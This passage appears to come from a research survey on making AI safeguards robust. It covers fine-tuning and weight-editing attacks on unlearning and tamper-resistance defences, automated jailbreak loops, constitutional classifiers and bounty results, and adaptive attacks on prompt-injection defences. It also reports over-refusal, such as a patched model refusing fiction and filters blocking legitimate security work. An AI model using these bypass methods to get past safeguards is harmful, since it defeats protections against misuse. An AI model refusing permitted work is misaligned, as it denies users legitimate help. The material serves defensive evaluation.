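STEREO has the same weakness. *TINA* (2026) recovered erased objects from models treated with STEREO in 72% of cases and Van Gogh's style in 44%, although prompt attacks had completely failed to recover the style. *TINA+* (2026) restored recognisable faces of three celebrities after STEREO had erased them, and concludes that resistance to text attacks doesn't imply that the visual knowledge is gone.

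These attacks are weaker evidence of remaining knowledge than the embedding attacks, because the attacker begins with a picture of what the model is supposed to have forgotten, and the starting noise carries much of that picture. Running the same attack on a generator that had never seen the celebrity would show how much of the likeness comes from the picture and how much from the weights.

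## Language models: unlearning and attacks on the weights

The attacks on image generators changed only the input, not the patched weights. Someone who downloads an open-weight language model can also change the weights, by fine-tuning them, deleting parts of the network or editing their values directly.

Filters and monitoring around a hosted model are no use once the weights are public, so the developer has to rely on safeguards built into the weights (Qi, Wei and colleagues, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024). *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found little public evidence that the leading developers of open-weight models test what their models can do after someone removes these safeguards.

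Qi and colleagues compare the problem to rating safes. A safe rated TL-15 can resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A claim about a model's resistance to attack also needs to include the attacker's tools and time. For fine-tuning, these are the data, the training settings and the number of steps.

### Simulating the attacker's training

A loop can include this attacker by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful data in each round, then adjusting the original so that the same fine-tuning would fail. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) made the first large attempt at this in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, with a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and tried to make it lose expert knowledge of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity that could help someone build a weapon.

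TAR starts with ordinary unlearning, which trains the model to turn its activations for the unwanted text into random noise. The loop then runs for 750 rounds:

1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy on the dangerous subject for 64 steps.
2. At several points during those steps, measure how well the copy is recovering.
3. Adjust the original weights to make that recovery worse, while preserving the model's performance on harmless text.
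4. Discard the copy.

In symbols, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ L_retain(θ)

where attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, L_TR is low when the attacked copy is useless on the dangerous subject, and L_retain is low when the model still works on harmless text. The two λs set the balance. This resembles the min-max objective for image classifiers, except that the attacker changes the weights instead of the picture and the simulated attack doesn't have to be the worst one possible.

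Calculating the exact gradient would require tracing how a small change to the original weights alters all 64 steps of the attack, which takes a lot of computation. TAR instead takes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones, as if the attack had added a fixed amount to each weight.

The choice of L_TR made a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's error as large as possible, the error jumped in the first few steps of the attack and then quickly fell. Rewarding the attacked copy instead for spreading its predictions evenly over the whole vocabulary kept the attacker's error high for all 64 steps.

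The table gives accuracy in per cent on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. The last column is an average over 26 fine-tuning attacks, which lasted 500 steps by default.

| Model | General knowledge | Biology before attack | Biology after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| First stage of TAR only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

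Before fine-tuning, ordinary unlearning appeared to work as well as TAR. TAR's loop prevented fine-tuning from recovering most of the biology knowledge, but the general-knowledge score fell by 12.6 percentage points. A version with less weight on resisting attacks scored 62.5% on general knowledge, but its biology score recovered to 39.9% after fine-tuning.

TAR's patches also worked against longer attacks than the ones used to make them. Early versions had failed against a two-stage attack that began with harmless text. When Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of this attack to the simulated attacks, biology accuracy after the 500-step version fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. However, their test set also included attacks added after they broke earlier versions of TAR. Some of the 26 test attacks were therefore in-loop, and the average of 35.2% probably makes the defence look stronger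 than it is.

TAR seems to block learning rather than remove knowledge. During one 1,000-step attack with biology text, the model's loss never fell below 7, so the typical probability it gave the correct next token never rose above about one in 1,100. A model never trained on virology would do much better, because it could still predict ordinary English.

### Testing TAR again

Qi and colleagues tested the published TAR model and an earlier defence called RepNoise, which also pushes the activations for harmful text towards noise. They used only fine-tuning attacks, which both defences were said to resist, and made small changes to the original tests.

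RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code always presented the examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them randomly, ran the attack five times, and found that a different order could be enough to defeat the defence. They found the same with TAR. Other small changes could also make the defences much weaker, including different training software, slightly different settings, and a new template for the test questions. One of their new attacks on TAR fine-tuned the model only on biology text that TAR was supposed to leave alone.

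In the first version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that TAR resisted 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In a later version, they explain that a software library had ignored their random seeds, so the test attacks used data orders already used in TAR's training. After they fixed this, five repeats of a 1,000-step attack all made little progress for the first 500 steps, but after that the results varied with the data order, which is about the smallest way an independent attacker can differ from an in-loop one. They now claim resistance to hundreds of steps.

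They also found that their supposedly harmless training data contained a lot of the dangerous material, which had left the model vulnerable to certain inputs even without fine-tuning. The weakness disappeared when they cleaned the data and retrained the model.

TAR was not unusual in this respect. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) cite a review which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best result in tests by outsiders is several hundred. Their own tests covered 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences, one of them TAR. They tried nine kinds of attack on each model, each with 40 combinations of settings, and counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by at most a tenth. Every model's harmfulness score rose above 0.74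 under at least one attack, on a scale where 1 means full and convincing compliance. These tests measured refusal, not whether a model had lost dangerous knowledge.

### Longer attacks, used many times

TAR simulates a new 64-step attack for every adjustment to the weights, so longer attacks quickly require too much compute. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes PATCHER, a loop that needs less compute. PATCHER is meant to keep a model refusing harmful requests after someone fine-tunes it, not to remove what the model knows.

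PATCHER runs for 15 rounds. In each, the attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 steps. Subtracting the original weights from the copy's weights gives the attack vector δ, a list of how far the attack moved each weight. The developer then trains the model for 1,000 steps with the same δ, minimising

½ L(θ + δ) + ½ L(θ)

where L is the error on safe answers to harmful requests. The model therefore learns to answer safely both as it is and with the attack's changes added to its weights. PATCHER needs only 0.3 attack steps for each adjustment, compared with TAR's 64. Training took 2.25 hours, or 1.55 with the two sides running in parallel, compared with one hour for plain safety training.

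PATCHER's developers justify the long attacks with a bound on how far the gradient used in training can be from the ideal one. If the real attack has T_test steps and the simulated one has T_train, which is no larger, the relative error is at most about

η [M₋ T_test + M₊ G (T_test − T_train)]

where η is the size of each training step, M₋ and M₊ describe how sharply the attacker's and the developer's error surfaces curve, and G limits the size of the attacker's gradient relative to the developer's. The bound shrinks as the simulated attack gets closer in length to the real one. Using the same δ for k steps adds a term proportional to η²k, which is small if η is small and k isn't too large.

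The experiments only partly match this theory. Training against 50-step attacks gave little protection, and lengthening them to 300 steps helped a great deal. But the test attack had 2,000 steps, so the gap shrank only from 1,950 steps to 1,700, which seems too little to explain the improvement. Reusing δ for longer also weakened the protection. The attack success rate on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, was 8.8% when the developer replaced δ every 200 steps, 11.0% at 500, and 18.2% at 1,000.

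The main tests used a small model with 1.5 billion weights. The attacker fine-tuned it on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 maths problems. The table gives the percentage of AdvBench requests that the model answered harmfully after this fine-tuning, for each of three sources of harmful examples.

| Source of the attacker's harmful examples | Plain safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
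| BeaverTails, also used in the simulated attacks | 56.0 | 91.2 | 18.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4 | 92.1 | 37.1 |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1 | 97.0 | 71.4 |

PATCHER worked well when the attacker used new examples from the same collection as those in the loop. When the attacker used Toxic-DPO instead, PATCHER was hardly better than plain safety training.

The comparison may be unfair to TAR, which is meant to start from a model that already has a safeguard. PATCHER's developers started from a model without safety training, and they don't mention adding any before running TAR. In a separate test on Llama 3 8B, they used a model released by TAR's developers, and the success rates were 90.7% for plain safety training, 80.8% for TAR and 56.4% for PATCHER.

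The large gap in the first row also depends on which language model judged the answers. Four other judges put PATCHER at between 14.0% and 21.9%, close to the original 18.2%, but put plain safety training at only 19.5% to 31.1%. This reduced PATCHER's lead from 38 percentage points to between 5 and 10. A student who labelled 200 of the answers by hand agreed fairly well with the original judge. That judge had flagged 42 of the 51 answers that the student considered harmful, and 12 that the student did not. PATCHER probably helps, but it is uncertain how much.

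### Attacks that PATCHER did not simulate

PATCHER was also tested against attackers who changed how they fine-tuned the model. The figures in this table are averaged over AdvBench and two other sets of harmful requests, and the harmful examples come from BeaverTails.

| Change to the attack | Plain safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 20.9 |
| General instructions in place of maths problems | 48.8 | 42.8 |
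| Different optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) | 55.7 | 44.9 |
| Different training objective | 46.8 | 44.6 |
| Larger training steps | 79.9 | 64.4 |

Each of these changes at least doubled the success rate against PATCHER. With the different training objective, PATCHER had almost no advantage left. Other changes made the attack worse, and one optimiser reduced its success rate to 4.0%. But an attacker with the weights can try many settings and keep the best.

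All of these attacks use fine-tuning, so the simulated attacker could have tried them, but it always used the same settings. The PATCHER paper suggests adding more optimisers, objectives and step sizes to the simulated attacks. That may work, as adding the two-stage attack did for TAR, but nobody has shown how many additions would be needed to cover what an attacker might try.

### Perturbing the activations

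In latent adversarial training, the attacker changes the model's activations instead of its prompt or weights. While the model processes a request, the attacker makes a small change to the activations, using the gradient to find the one that best brings out a harmful answer. The developer then trains the model to answer safely despite the change. The procedure is almost the same as projected gradient descent on images, with activations in place of pixels. A developer can't list every jailbreak, but any jailbreak has to act through the activations, so a model that resists all small changes to them might also resist prompts that nobody has thought of.

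PATCHER's developers compared the two methods on three types of jailbreak, again with AdvBench requests. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Jailbreak | Plain safety training | Latent adversarial training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search for a suffix to add to the request | 53.5 | 47.0 | 15.0 |
| Examples of harmful answers in the prompt | 12.0 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Another language model rewording the request | 95.5 | 55.0 | 53.5 |

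Latent adversarial training helped most against reworded requests and only slightly against the automated search. PATCHER did at least as well against all three attacks, although it had trained only against changes to the weights. Latent adversarial training doesn't seem to protect against changes to the weights, because one of the models that Hossain and colleagues broke by tampering had been through it. The developers of one of the two methods ran the jailbreak comparison and tested a single small model, so it is weak evidence that PATCHER is better.

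### Why a little retraining restores so much

Other researchers have tried to make unlearning resist relearning without simulating attacks. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) first investigated why relearning is so easy. They recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activations on text it was supposed to forget and calculated their principal components, the independent directions in which the activations vary, ordered from most variation to least. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along these components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Relearning reversed a much smaller share of the change along the minor components.

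A simplified mathematical model of training gives the same pattern. If the activations have variance σ² along some direction, the share of the change that an attacker reverses in T steps is roughly

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where c is a constant. Suppose an attack reverses 90% of the change along a dominant component. Along a component with a hundredth of the variance, the same attack would reverse only about 2%. To reach 90% there, the attacker would need a hundred times as many steps. Xiao and colleagues argue that even a very long attack might fail along the minor components, because the gradients from different examples tend to cancel out.

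Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning error, so that training concentrates on the minor ones. They combined it with CIR, an earlier method that removes dominant components from the gradients, and tested the combination with Deeb and Roger's retraining test. The table gives accuracy in per cent. MLP Breaking is an unlearning method that makes some of the network's activations as different as possible from the original ones.

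| Method | General knowledge | Cybersecurity after unlearning | Cybersecurity after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking with both | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

Retraining restored about nine-tenths of the original model's advantage over guessing after RMU, but only about a fifth after the best combination, which removed almost no general knowledge. Most of the improvement came from CIR, since MCU on its own helped little. This is a much better trade-off than TAR's, though the tests covered different subjects and attacks. The method's developers reported this result, and the TAR and RepNoise results showed that such figures can change a lot when outsiders vary the attack.

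### Resistance from a broken model

A model can also fail to relearn because unlearning has badly damaged it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) applied the same relearning attack to 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each unlearned with a different method, and measured how much accuracy on hazardous biology and cybersecurity came back.

Five of the models had lost some of this knowledge but still handled ordinary text well, and they regained between 5.9 and 30.2 percentage points. Three others had collapsed, so their small gains of at most 1.2 points are not good evidence of resistance. Their perplexity on ordinary encyclopaedia text, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each point, had risen by a factor of a hundred to a thousand, and they scored close to chance on biology and computer security questions they should still have been able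 to answer. The last three models regained almost nothing because unlearning had barely changed them.

TRIAGE tells these cases apart by measuring how sensitive the model's error is to each weight. For a set of texts, the sensitivity of weight i is the average of

(∂L/∂θᵢ)²

the squared slope of the error L with respect to that weight. Ataee and Triantafillou calculate this before and after unlearning, using the dangerous subject, related harmless subjects and ordinary text. In the collapsed models, sensitivity on ordinary text had shifted by 11% to 15%. In the five working models it had mostly shifted by about 2% or less, with larger shifts on the dangerous subject. They don't treat a large shift on the dangerous subject as proof of removal. Among the working and barely changed models, those with larger shifts tended to regain more.

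A collapsed model nearly meets the definition of removal, because restoring the capability would mean rebuilding much of the model. A relearning test therefore needs a utility check both before and after the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues report that when TAR kept dangerous knowledge low after an attack, the model's accuracy on other subjects was low too. They consider this acceptable because the attacker is responsible for keeping the model useful. But the same loss of accuracy could harm an honest user whose fine-tuning data happens to include some of the forbidden biology. When they fine-tuned the model on economics alone, it improved by 5 percentage points and regained little of the biology.

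Another defence, SEAM, causes this collapse deliberately. It shapes the weights so that every step of training towards harmful answers also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. An attacker can avoid this collapse by editing the weights directly instead of training the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used such an edit to raise the success rate on AdvBench from 0% to 96% against SEAM and from 4% to 62% against TAR. Adding this attack to the defences' training reduced success rates by only 10% to 20%.

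### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

The most durable results so far come from methods that don't patch the old weights. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, while TAR reliably withstood about 500. These counts aren't directly comparable, because the number of examples per step varies. The 2,000-step attack on PATCHER processed 8,000 examples, while some of the 1,000-step attacks on TAR processed 64,000. But the attack on the filtered models used 300 million tokens of text and was long by any of these measures.

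Filtering has to happen before pretraining, the most expensive stage of making a model, so it can't be applied to an existing one. If the developer later decides that another subject is dangerous, it has to filter the data and pretrain again, whereas it could run TAR or PATCHER on the finished model in hours or days. Filtering also requires the developer to recognise the dangerous documents in advance.

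Distillation trains one model to copy another's outputs. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean, only the copy that started from random weights was slow to learn the language. A developer can therefore suppress a capability in an existing model with ordinary unlearning, then train a new network from random weights to copy the suppressed model. The new network learns only from the outputs, so it doesn't inherit knowledge that the old weights contain but the outputs never reveal.

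Although the developer doesn't have to find every document about the virus, it has to train a whole new network, which is far more expensive than an ordinary patch. The evidence is also more limited than for filtering, because the comparison with Korean used small models and only 500 steps of fine-tuning.

The unlearning also has to work on all the text used for distillation. If a developer distilled a model that still gave the answers in Hindi, as Doshi and Stickland's did, and the text included virology in Hindi, the new model could learn the answers from the old model's outputs.

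## Jailbreak defence: raising the cost of attack

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can leave dangerous knowledge in the weights, train the chatbot to refuse, and put filters around it. Some of that knowledge has legitimate uses. For example, security staff need to know how attackers break into computers. The loop's purpose is then to make a jailbreak take more time, skill or money than an attacker is willing to spend.

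### Measuring the cost

The attack success rate does not measure how much effort an attack takes. A program may be able to make a thousand attempts in an hour, so a method that works once in a thousand tries could still succeed about once an hour. Researchers therefore also count the queries (messages to the system) or hours of work an attacker needs for each success.

The hours needed to find a jailbreak can be counted for the successful tester alone or for the whole group. If fifty testers each spend 30 hours on a system and one of them finds a jailbreak, the successful tester needed 30 hours, but the group spent 1,500. The first figure indicates how soon a skilled or lucky attacker might get through, and the second indicates how much work an organisation should expect to pay for.

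The effort an attack takes also depends on how many questions each jailbreak works for. Making a weapon takes many steps, so the attacker needs many answers. A universal jailbreak works for most questions on a subject, so the attacker has to find only one instead of a new one for each question.

Some jailbreaks make the answers worse. A common measure called StrongREJECT scores each answer as

(1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

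where r is 1 if the model refuses and 0 otherwise, and s and c rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0, and the most detailed and convincing answer scores 1. An answer with s = 4 and c = 3 scores 0.625. Neither rating checks the facts, so a confident but wrong answer can score well.

### Automated loops

The apparent success of MART, the 2023 loop in which one language model attacked another, depends on the prompts and the judge. The table gives the percentage of prompts that drew an unsafe answer, according to a scoring model.

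| Prompts | Before the loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written test prompts | 31.4 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Another group's test prompts | 26.7 | 15.1 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| New prompts from the loop's attacker | – | 29.7 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 10.2 |

Ge and colleagues stopped after four rounds because too few attacks still worked to provide enough training material for another. They expected further progress to need outside help, such as human testers or other jailbreak methods. Both sets of test prompts were fixed lists, so the patched model was not tested against an independent attacker who could adapt to it.

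The scoring model in the table had also selected the training examples, so the target may have learned to produce answers that this particular model scores well. When people judged the answers to the hand-written prompts, the unsafe share fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, a reduction of about half, compared with 85% under the scoring model. Helpfulness scores on ordinary questions dropped by 3% to 4% between the first round and the fourth, but Ge and colleagues did not separately count refusals of harmless requests. *Peer Pressure* (2026), which trains populations of attackers and filters against each other, avoids the scoring problem by using different judges for training and testing. It also tests the filters on attacks from outside the loop.

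A later loop shows how much a fixed list of test prompts can mislead. In *SEAS*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran three rounds on a version of Llama 3 8B that had no safety training. On the fixed list, the attack success rate fell from 62.2% to 7.0%. They also saved the attacker and the target after each round and tested every saved attacker against every saved target. The table gives the attackers' success rates in per cent.

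| Attacker | Original target | Target after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| After round 1 | 88.2 | 59.0 | 14.6 | 7.1 |
| After round 2 | 91.3 | 90.6 | 51.5 | 24.9 |
| After round 3 | 95.2 | 97.1 | 92.9 | 74.0 |

The final target almost always resisted the original attacker but failed three times out of four against the newest one, whose prompts no patch had yet used. An attacker that kept training succeeded more often at the end of the loop than at the start. The target's score on a general conversation test stayed about the same, helped by the ordinary training examples that Diao and colleagues mixed in.

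### Harmless requests that look harmful

The three-round loop in *CHASE* did better against outside attackers. The loop's own attacker started with no examples of jailbreaks and learned by trial and error to reword harmful requests. Its reward multiplied two scores, one for getting past the target's refusals and one for how well the answer served the original request. If rewording made a request harmless, the attacker therefore earned almost nothing, even when the target answered.

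The StrongREJECT score, averaged over two sets of requests, fell from 0.56 to 0.06 under AutoDAN, a held-out attack that evolves prompts through repeated selection. Under PAIR, which rewrites its prompt after each refusal, the score fell only from 0.67 to 0.25. On one of the two sets, translating requests into less common languages worked slightly better after the loop than before, though the score was still only 0.104.

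The variety of the training attacks affected how broadly the defence worked. When the researchers replaced their attacker's prompts with ones from PAIR and ran a single round, the score under PAIR fell by 72% to 87%, but two other attacks, TAP and PAP, worked almost as well as before. With the original prompts, one round reduced the scores under all three attacks, though PAIR by much less.

The quality of the answers matters because the raw success rate alone can make a defence seem to be failing. Over three rounds, the in-loop attacker's raw success rate rose from 51% to 76%, but the average StrongREJECT score for its attacks fell from 0.47 to 0.22 because the answers became vaguer and less convincing.

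The patched model refused none of 100 everyday requests, but these came from the same collection as the harmless examples in its training. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, it answered only 44.4% of the prompts, and only 8% of those about violence in games and stories. Its score on a general conversation test dropped from 7.42 to 5.50. All these figures describe the model after one round, and the paper reports none for the two further rounds that made it safer.

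The attacker had learned to wrap harmful requests in fiction, while the harmless training examples were ordinary requests. The target could therefore reduce its training errors by refusing all fictional requests. The researchers consider this a reasonable trade-off because many real jailbreaks also use fiction, but it would probably make the model less useful to novelists.

In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by disguising harmless prompts too. They trained a filter that reads each prompt before it reaches the chatbot. The attacker's collection of disguises grew from 50 to 200 during the loop, partly from public sources and partly by combining and altering existing ones. In each of 20 rounds, the filter trained on 25 disguised harmful prompts, 225 disguised harmless ones, and the undisguised version of each, so a disguise was no longer a sign of harm.

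The finished filter let through 97.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. This isn't directly comparable with the 44.4% in *CHASE*, because a chatbot behind the filter could still refuse, but it suggests that a loop can stop jailbreaks without blocking fiction. The filter also let through 80.0% of another set of harmless prompts that filters often block. This fell to 59.0% without disguised harmless examples in training, and to 25.0% without any harmless examples.

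The filter caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine public collections, compared with 84.7% for the filter it started from. Qi and colleagues also kept some families of attack out of the loop. These attacks got past an early version of the filter 54% of the time and the final version 26%. A real attacker could probably do better, since the researchers wrote these prompts in advance and didn't adjust them to the filter's responses.

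### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a loop with human attackers to improve the filters on its commercial products. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two filters, one that reads the user's prompt and one that reads the chatbot's answer as it is being written. Both are trained on artificial examples that follow a "constitution", a written description of what is harmful and what is allowed. When a new threat appears, the company can change the description and generate new examples.

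*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three successors to the original design. Further testing of that design had found two kinds of attack. Reconstruction attacks scatter a forbidden request through harmless-looking text and have the chatbot reassemble it. Obfuscation attacks get the chatbot to disguise its answer, for instance in code words that only someone who has read the prompt can understand. A filter that sees only one side of the conversation can miss both kinds.

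The first successor, an exchange classifier, reads the answer together with the prompt. It needed 50% more computation than the original pair, so the next version used a small classifier to screen all conversations and sent only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The latest version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe on the chatbot's own activations, which adds almost no computation because the chatbot has already calculated them. The probe passes about 5.5% of conversations to the larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

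Anthropic offered outside testers rewards for a universal jailbreak that answered eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues call a jailbreak "high-risk" if it answered more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In the table, compute is relative to the original pair, and the refusal rate is the share of real users' requests that each system would block.

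| System | Test queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight | Refusal rate | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Two-stage with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Testers found 18.7 high-risk jailbreaks per million queries against the original pair and 5.1 against the latest system. Chance could explain some of this drop, because the latest rate comes from one jailbreak in 198,000 queries. At the original rate, testers would have found about four, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The combined results for the three successors are stronger evidence. Testers found 8 jailbreaks in about a million queries, compared with about 19 expected at the original rate. However, the systems guarded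 different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and the questions before testing the two-stage system.

The time each successful tester needed did not rise steadily. The four jailbreaks that answered all eight questions on the original pair took an average of 27 hours each, by the testers' own account, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100. High-risk jailbreaks of the two-stage system took 33 hours on average. The only one against the latest system took 30, although that was longer than the quickest against each of the other systems. Together, the testers spent about 1,736 hours on the latest system, nearly sixty times what the successful tester spent.

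The zero for the two-stage system covers only the testers in the reward programme. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. The number of hours or queries needed to break a filter therefore depends as much on who is attacking as on the filter itself.

Getting past a filter can also reduce the quality of the answers. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly when asked normally, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. An attacker using the attack with the lower score would often receive wrong instructions. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise would reduce accuracy less, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge.

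The latest system refused 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000, in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, down from 0.38% of real requests for the first generation. Few people ask a chatbot about dangerous chemicals or viruses, so the average could be low even if those who do are refused much more often. The probe flagged harmless science questions more often than the separate classifiers did, so biologists may run into the filter far more often than other users.

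Anthropic doesn't expect to find every jailbreak before release. Its 2025 report on safeguards for weapons-related knowledge sets the goal of being "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model. It also covers the testing of successive filters and a "jailbreak rapid response" process.

### Re-testing with adaptive attackers

Many published defences have looked strong only because their developers tested them with weak attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others, re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

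The automated attackers adapted to each defence by running a loop of their own. They proposed prompts, scored the results and used the best prompts to propose more. In some experiments, a language model suggested changes to the best prompts so far. In others, the attacking model updated its weights after each batch of scores. In a separate competition, more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

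Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching protect an AI agent by making the user's instructions stand out from text in emails and web pages. Against these defences, a standard list of injections succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The search also got past Model Armor, a commercial filter from Google, more than 90% of the time, and past PIGuard, the most resistant filter, 71% of the time. The attacker could see the filters' confidence scores, which outsiders may not be able to do.

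Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same suspicious action both times, the instruction must have come from the email or web page. The search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how MELON worked, and 95% once the attacker had a description of it. Secrecy made the attack somewhat harder, but anyone can learn how MELON works from the published paper.

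On a selection of the defences and scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person in the competition succeeded in every case. A typical person would not necessarily have succeeded, because the whole group, like Anthropic's testers, put in much more effort than the person who got through.

Three of the 12 defences had trained a model on attacks. One of them, circuit breaking, failed on every request in the new test. Nasr and colleagues argue that these three failed because they had trained on fixed or weak attacks, and that in image classifiers only training with attacks optimised inside the training loop has given real robustness. Qi and colleagues later attacked four language models from two attack-and-patch loops, one of them *MAGIC*, and succeeded on 92% to 100% of requests, which weakens the hope that Nasr and colleagues' argument leaves for such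 loops. The attacks needed an average of 3 to 21 queries, depending on the model.

These results don't contradict Anthropic's. Nasr and colleagues did not test constitutional classifiers, and they counted a jailbreak as a success if it worked for one request. Anthropic's testers had to find a single method that drew detailed answers to most of eight questions. A defence could do well by Anthropic's measure and badly by Nasr's if attackers can always get one answer but need a new method for the next question.

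### How long the higher cost lasts

Making attacks harder is most useful when the attacker is an ordinary customer and the company can watch for failed attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of working and a 4% chance of getting the attacker's account closed. The attacker then has a one in five chance of succeeding before losing the account, and would need about five accounts on average. In a laboratory test without account closures, the same attacker would always succeed eventually. Most of the tests described here leave out such monitoring, so they may understate how hard it is to attack a real product.

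The developer can also limit how long a jailbreak remains useful. Spending 30 hours to find a method is more worthwhile if it works for a year than if the developer patches it the next day. OpenAI takes this approach with its Atlas browser agent, which it retrains on new prompt injections.

Nasr and colleagues take a stricter view. They assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all. They accept that a system can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone can perform, as with a good code in cryptography. But they don't consider a defence secure in that sense if a cluster of rented chips could defeat it in a day.

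Red-teaming also can't establish the least effort an attack requires. It measures the effort needed with the best method the testers had, and a new method could suddenly need much less. Qi and colleagues tried several automated attackers on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, allowing each up to 60 queries per request. TAP, an attack from 2023, succeeded on 1.5% of requests, the attacker from *MAGIC* on 36.2%, and DARWIN's attacker on 78.2%, with an average of 28 queries.

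DARWIN's attacker rewrote prompts with a small open-weight language model, which had seven billion weights and could run on a single graphics card. Its effectiveness came mostly from a collection of 200 disguises, which Qi and colleagues have published. The answers it got from Claude had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.47, including failures, so many were less than fully detailed. But getting some harmful answer had clearly become easier.

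Publication also lets other people use a jailbreak with little effort. If one person spends 100 hours finding a jailbreak and posts it online, the next thousand users spend a few minutes each until the company patches it. The speed of the patch matters more for stopping these users than the difficulty of the original search. But even a fast patch may come too late to stop someone who wants instructions for a weapon, because the company can't take back an answer it has already given.

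Making attacks harder therefore protects against people who have limited skill, need many answers, and can't easily get new accounts. It protects much less against a well-funded group that can run its own automated search. Figures from human testers also go out of date as attacking programs improve. Finding out how much effort it now takes to break Cunningham and colleagues' filter would require repeating their tests with the best current automated attackers.

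### Misuse filters in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable, a leading model with strong hacking abilities, behind filters for cybersecurity and biology. On 12 June 2026, it announced that the US government had ordered it to block access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. To comply, the company suspended the model for everyone. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the government reportedly acted after warnings that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak that got past the safeguards.

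Anthropic later restored access worldwide. Anthropic (2026) says it had given the model's filters a larger "safety margin" than those of earlier models, so they block a request unless it looks clearly safe. This catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work. For example, the company intends to let people look for software flaws that other widely available models could also find, but the filters still block a large fraction of these requests. The company also blocks penetration testing, in which a client hires someone to break into its systems, until it has better ways to identify trustworthy users.

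The same document proposes a scale for the severity of jailbreaks that help with hacking, from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the last. Four scores determine the level:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

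Two of these directly measure how much effort an attack takes. A published jailbreak gets the highest score for ease of discovery, while one that took months of specialist work gets zero. Anthropic can raise the final level above the calculated one, for example if no patch is likely soon, but can't lower it.

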